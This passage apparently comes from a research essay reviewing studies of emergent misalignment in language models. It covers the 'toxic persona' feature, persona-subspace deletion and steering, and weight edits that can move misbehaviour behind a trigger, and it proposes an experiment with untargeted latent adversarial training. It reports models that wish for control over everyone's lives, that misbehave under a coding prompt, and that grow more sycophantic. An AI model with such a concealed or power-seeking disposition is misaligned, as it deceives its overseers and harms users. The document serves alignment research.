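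The strongest was a feature named the "toxic persona". In the pretraining data it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. GPT-4o steered with it answered in the style of a cartoon villain, and when asked for one wish, it wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The change in this feature separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every well-behaved one. With as little as 5% bad data in the training mixture, the feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment tests still scored zero.

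Wang and colleagues then retrained the insecure-code model on good data to reverse its misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%. The health advice lowered the activation of the toxic persona feature but didn't return it to its baseline. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another subject therefore suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left more of its source in place than secure code did.

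A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), looked at the features whose activation had fallen most in the misaligned models. Many of them relate to giving explanations and practical advice. The one that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply, and turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with hardly any loss of coherence. Turning such features down in the original model caused only limited misalignment. A broad disposition of this kind therefore involves at least two changes, with a bad character becoming more active and the usual helpful one less active.

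### Removing and adding a persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after bad training. Nadaf found a similar structure before any bad training, in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, the difference in latents reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, including code and medicine, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.51 across subjects, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

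Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting the subspace from its latents at every step. Abbas and colleagues used the same operation on refusal, but with one direction instead of several. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, with none on any of 83 groups of test questions. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

The deletion also eliminated the narrow habit of reckless advice that the training was meant to teach, and adherence to the trained task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This makes the result harder to interpret. The deletion may have removed a misaligned disposition, or it may have removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character, including one in a novel. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. The adherence score also came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a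 general rise in alignment would lower it automatically.

When the subspace was added to the model without any fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers rose with the dose, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent at each dose. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. So a change to the latents can bring out the disposition in a normal chat model.

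The results are less encouraging once the disposition has formed. Deleting the subspace from an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers removed only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training:

- The first tried to separate the disposition from the model's ability to portray a bad character and delete only the disposition. The ability suffered more than the disposition did.
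- Another subtracted the persona's share of the weight change that bad training had caused. That share was only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it did not reduce the misalignment.
- The last cleared the subspace from the weights that write into the residual stream. Adding the persona back to the latents then revived the misbehaviour at the same dose as before, and when Nadaf extracted the persona again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit had cleared.

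With a trigger prompt, the model from the last edit again preferred misaligned answers, strongly enough to count as a return of the disposition. This was a single measurement, but it suggests that an edit can move misbehaviour behind a trigger, where ordinary tests would miss it. All three edits translated latents into weights in the same way, and other edits might do better. Nadaf judged the edits by the probabilities the model assigned to certain prepared answers, not by reading what it wrote.

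### A disposition shaped by its training data

If every misaligned model had the same persona, researchers could extract it from one model and train others against it. The evidence for a shared persona is mixed. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that their latents had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90.

Drake and Eberstadt found that the directions for different personas were much less similar after correcting for latents varying more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. The correction lowered the similarity between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity was 0.27, between code and medicine. Directions from repeated training on insecure code alone had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so measurement noise doesn't explain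 the low values.

The form of the data may explain some of the disagreement. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice was 0.77, while the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Deleting the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but deleting the insecure-code model's direction from it raised them to 15.3%. Deleting a direction taken from another misaligned model can therefore make a model more misaligned, which supports using an adversary that does not need to know the direction beforehand.

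Li and colleagues also found that the disposition weakens with distance from the data that caused it. They took 822 questions from real chats that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before the bad training, they measured how far the model's latents for each question lay from its average latents for the training prompts. After the training, another language model scored the model's answers for evil. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers to more distant questions were always less evil. Models instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, so Li and colleagues reject the idea that emergent misalignment amounts to adopting a general evil persona.

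The persona account holds in a weaker form. Steering experiments show that a persona direction can cause broad misbehaviour, but the distance results show that actual bad training spreads that misbehaviour unevenly. This matters when choosing good examples for untargeted training, because the disposition would be weaker on examples far from the unknown bad data, leaving the adversary less to exploit. A developer who doesn't know where a disposition came from can't choose examples close to its source, and has to use varied ones instead.

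### Would an untargeted adversary choose the persona?

A latent change that elicits the disposition exists, so a latent adversary could in principle find it. But the untargeted adversary searches for the change that most raises the loss on good answers, which may not be the one that brings out a bad character.

Wang and colleagues made the most relevant measurement while studying why bad data activates the toxic persona. They steered the original GPT-4o towards the persona and recorded the loss on each of their training sets. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Moving towards the persona therefore makes good answers less likely, even on subjects like car maintenance or personal finance, so an untargeted adversary has some incentive to move that way.

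Wang and colleagues did not compare the persona with other directions, and the adversary uses the best direction available. In their first sweep through the features, they steered by 0.4 times the normal size of the latents. If the adversary's change has a component along the persona equal to a tenth of its length, matching that steering would take a change four times the normal size of the latents. A change that large would almost certainly produce gibberish.

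This invented example exaggerates the difficulty in one way, since the full misbehaviour doesn't have to appear for training to help. On the first-order analysis described earlier, training can correct any movement towards the persona that raises the loss. But most of the correction would go to whatever else the adversary had disturbed.

Nadaf found that, near the trained model, a measure of the model's behavioural loss has about seven times as much curvature along the persona directions as along random ones, so the persona is not a flat region that training would overlook. But Nadaf measured this curvature by changing weights, while a latent adversary changes activations, and no one has established how closely the two correspond.

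The assistant features suggest what a competing direction might look like. OpenAI found that turning down the strongest of them made answers creative and whimsical instead of clear and practical. That would probably raise the loss on a plain, useful reply substantially, so an adversary could use its budget to weaken this feature and cause little misalignment. Training would then teach the model to answer helpfully even when its assistant persona is weak. That might protect the model, since bad training weakens the persona too, but nobody has tested any of this.

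The adversary's changes also need not be consistent in the way a persona is. Nadaf and the OpenAI researchers added the same vector at every word of every answer. An untargeted adversary computes a separate change for each word fragment of each example, and its objective doesn't reward making the changes agree. It may therefore mostly find changes that each work on only one sentence. Chen and colleagues did reward consistency across requests in their target-free adversary, which found several distinct styles of compliance.

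Drake and Eberstadt have indirect evidence that training would respond in the right way if the adversary did push towards the persona. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering its latents away from the persona. Once the steering was removed, the finished model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time, compared with 24.2% after training without steering. Steering in random directions gave between 15.5% and 19.4%. They infer that training had strengthened the persona to compensate for the steering, and that the excess showed once the steering stopped.

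The same reasoning in reverse favours latent training. If an adversary adds the persona while the model practises good answers, the weights should learn to counteract it, and that correction should remain once the adversary is removed. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar effect, adding a persona direction during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the weights to develop the trait. There is also some reassuring evidence about side effects. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model towards the persona as it trained on insecure code, it became no more broadly misaligned than a model steered in a random direction. However, they used only one random seed, a small model and exclusively bad data.

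A repeated search might also have an advantage over a fixed list of features. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised changes to features already known to carry misalignment while they fine-tuned a model. This suppressed the misalignment for one pass through the data, but it came back with continued training. An adversary that searches again on every batch could find a disposition that had moved, provided that perturbing its new location also raised the loss on good answers.

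### The experiment that is missing

A non-exhaustive search by method and by model organism, covering work up to early December 2026, found no published experiment that ran untargeted latent adversarial training on a broadly misaligned model. Le and colleagues came close with their training on character traits, but they started from ordinary chat models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests safeguards that developers can apply during harmful fine-tuning, including interleaved good data, persona steering and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The drift penalty also interfered with harmless training. On a set of algebra tasks, the model trained with it learned the ordinary rules but none of the harder tiers.

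The missing experiment would be easy to run, since the model organisms and the code for the method are public. Its results would also be easy to misread, because training on good data alone removes so much of the misalignment. Besides the results from OpenAI, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B model behaved well again after about 40 good examples. They suspect that both the misalignment and its repair are brittle surface effects that depend on the data. Any method that trains on good answers would therefore appear to succeed on the usual questions, and latent training could be credited with an improvement that came from the good answers.

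A better test would use the failures that remain after training on good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation. But it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when given a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original bad data.

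An informative experiment could start with copies of a model like that one. Researchers would train some copies on more good data, some on the same data with random latent changes, and some on the same data with the untargeted adversary. None of the training examples would use the coding prompt. The researchers would then restore the coding prompt, count misaligned answers, and measure whether the toxic persona feature had returned to its baseline. They could repeat the measurements after further fine-tuning, since that often brings hidden behaviour back.

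Tests of untargeted latent adversarial training would need to check other dispositions too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports the closest existing test of training pressure that names no particular failure. The researchers first fine-tuned models on misaligned data, then trained them to be consistent, using automatically generated labels. Two variants of the consistency training reduced the distance between internal representations. Two other variants reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of runs. Every variant increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. An experiment that measured only emergent misalignment would have counted some of those models as improved even though they had become more sycophantic, the same fault that OpenAI's evaluations missed in GPT-4o.
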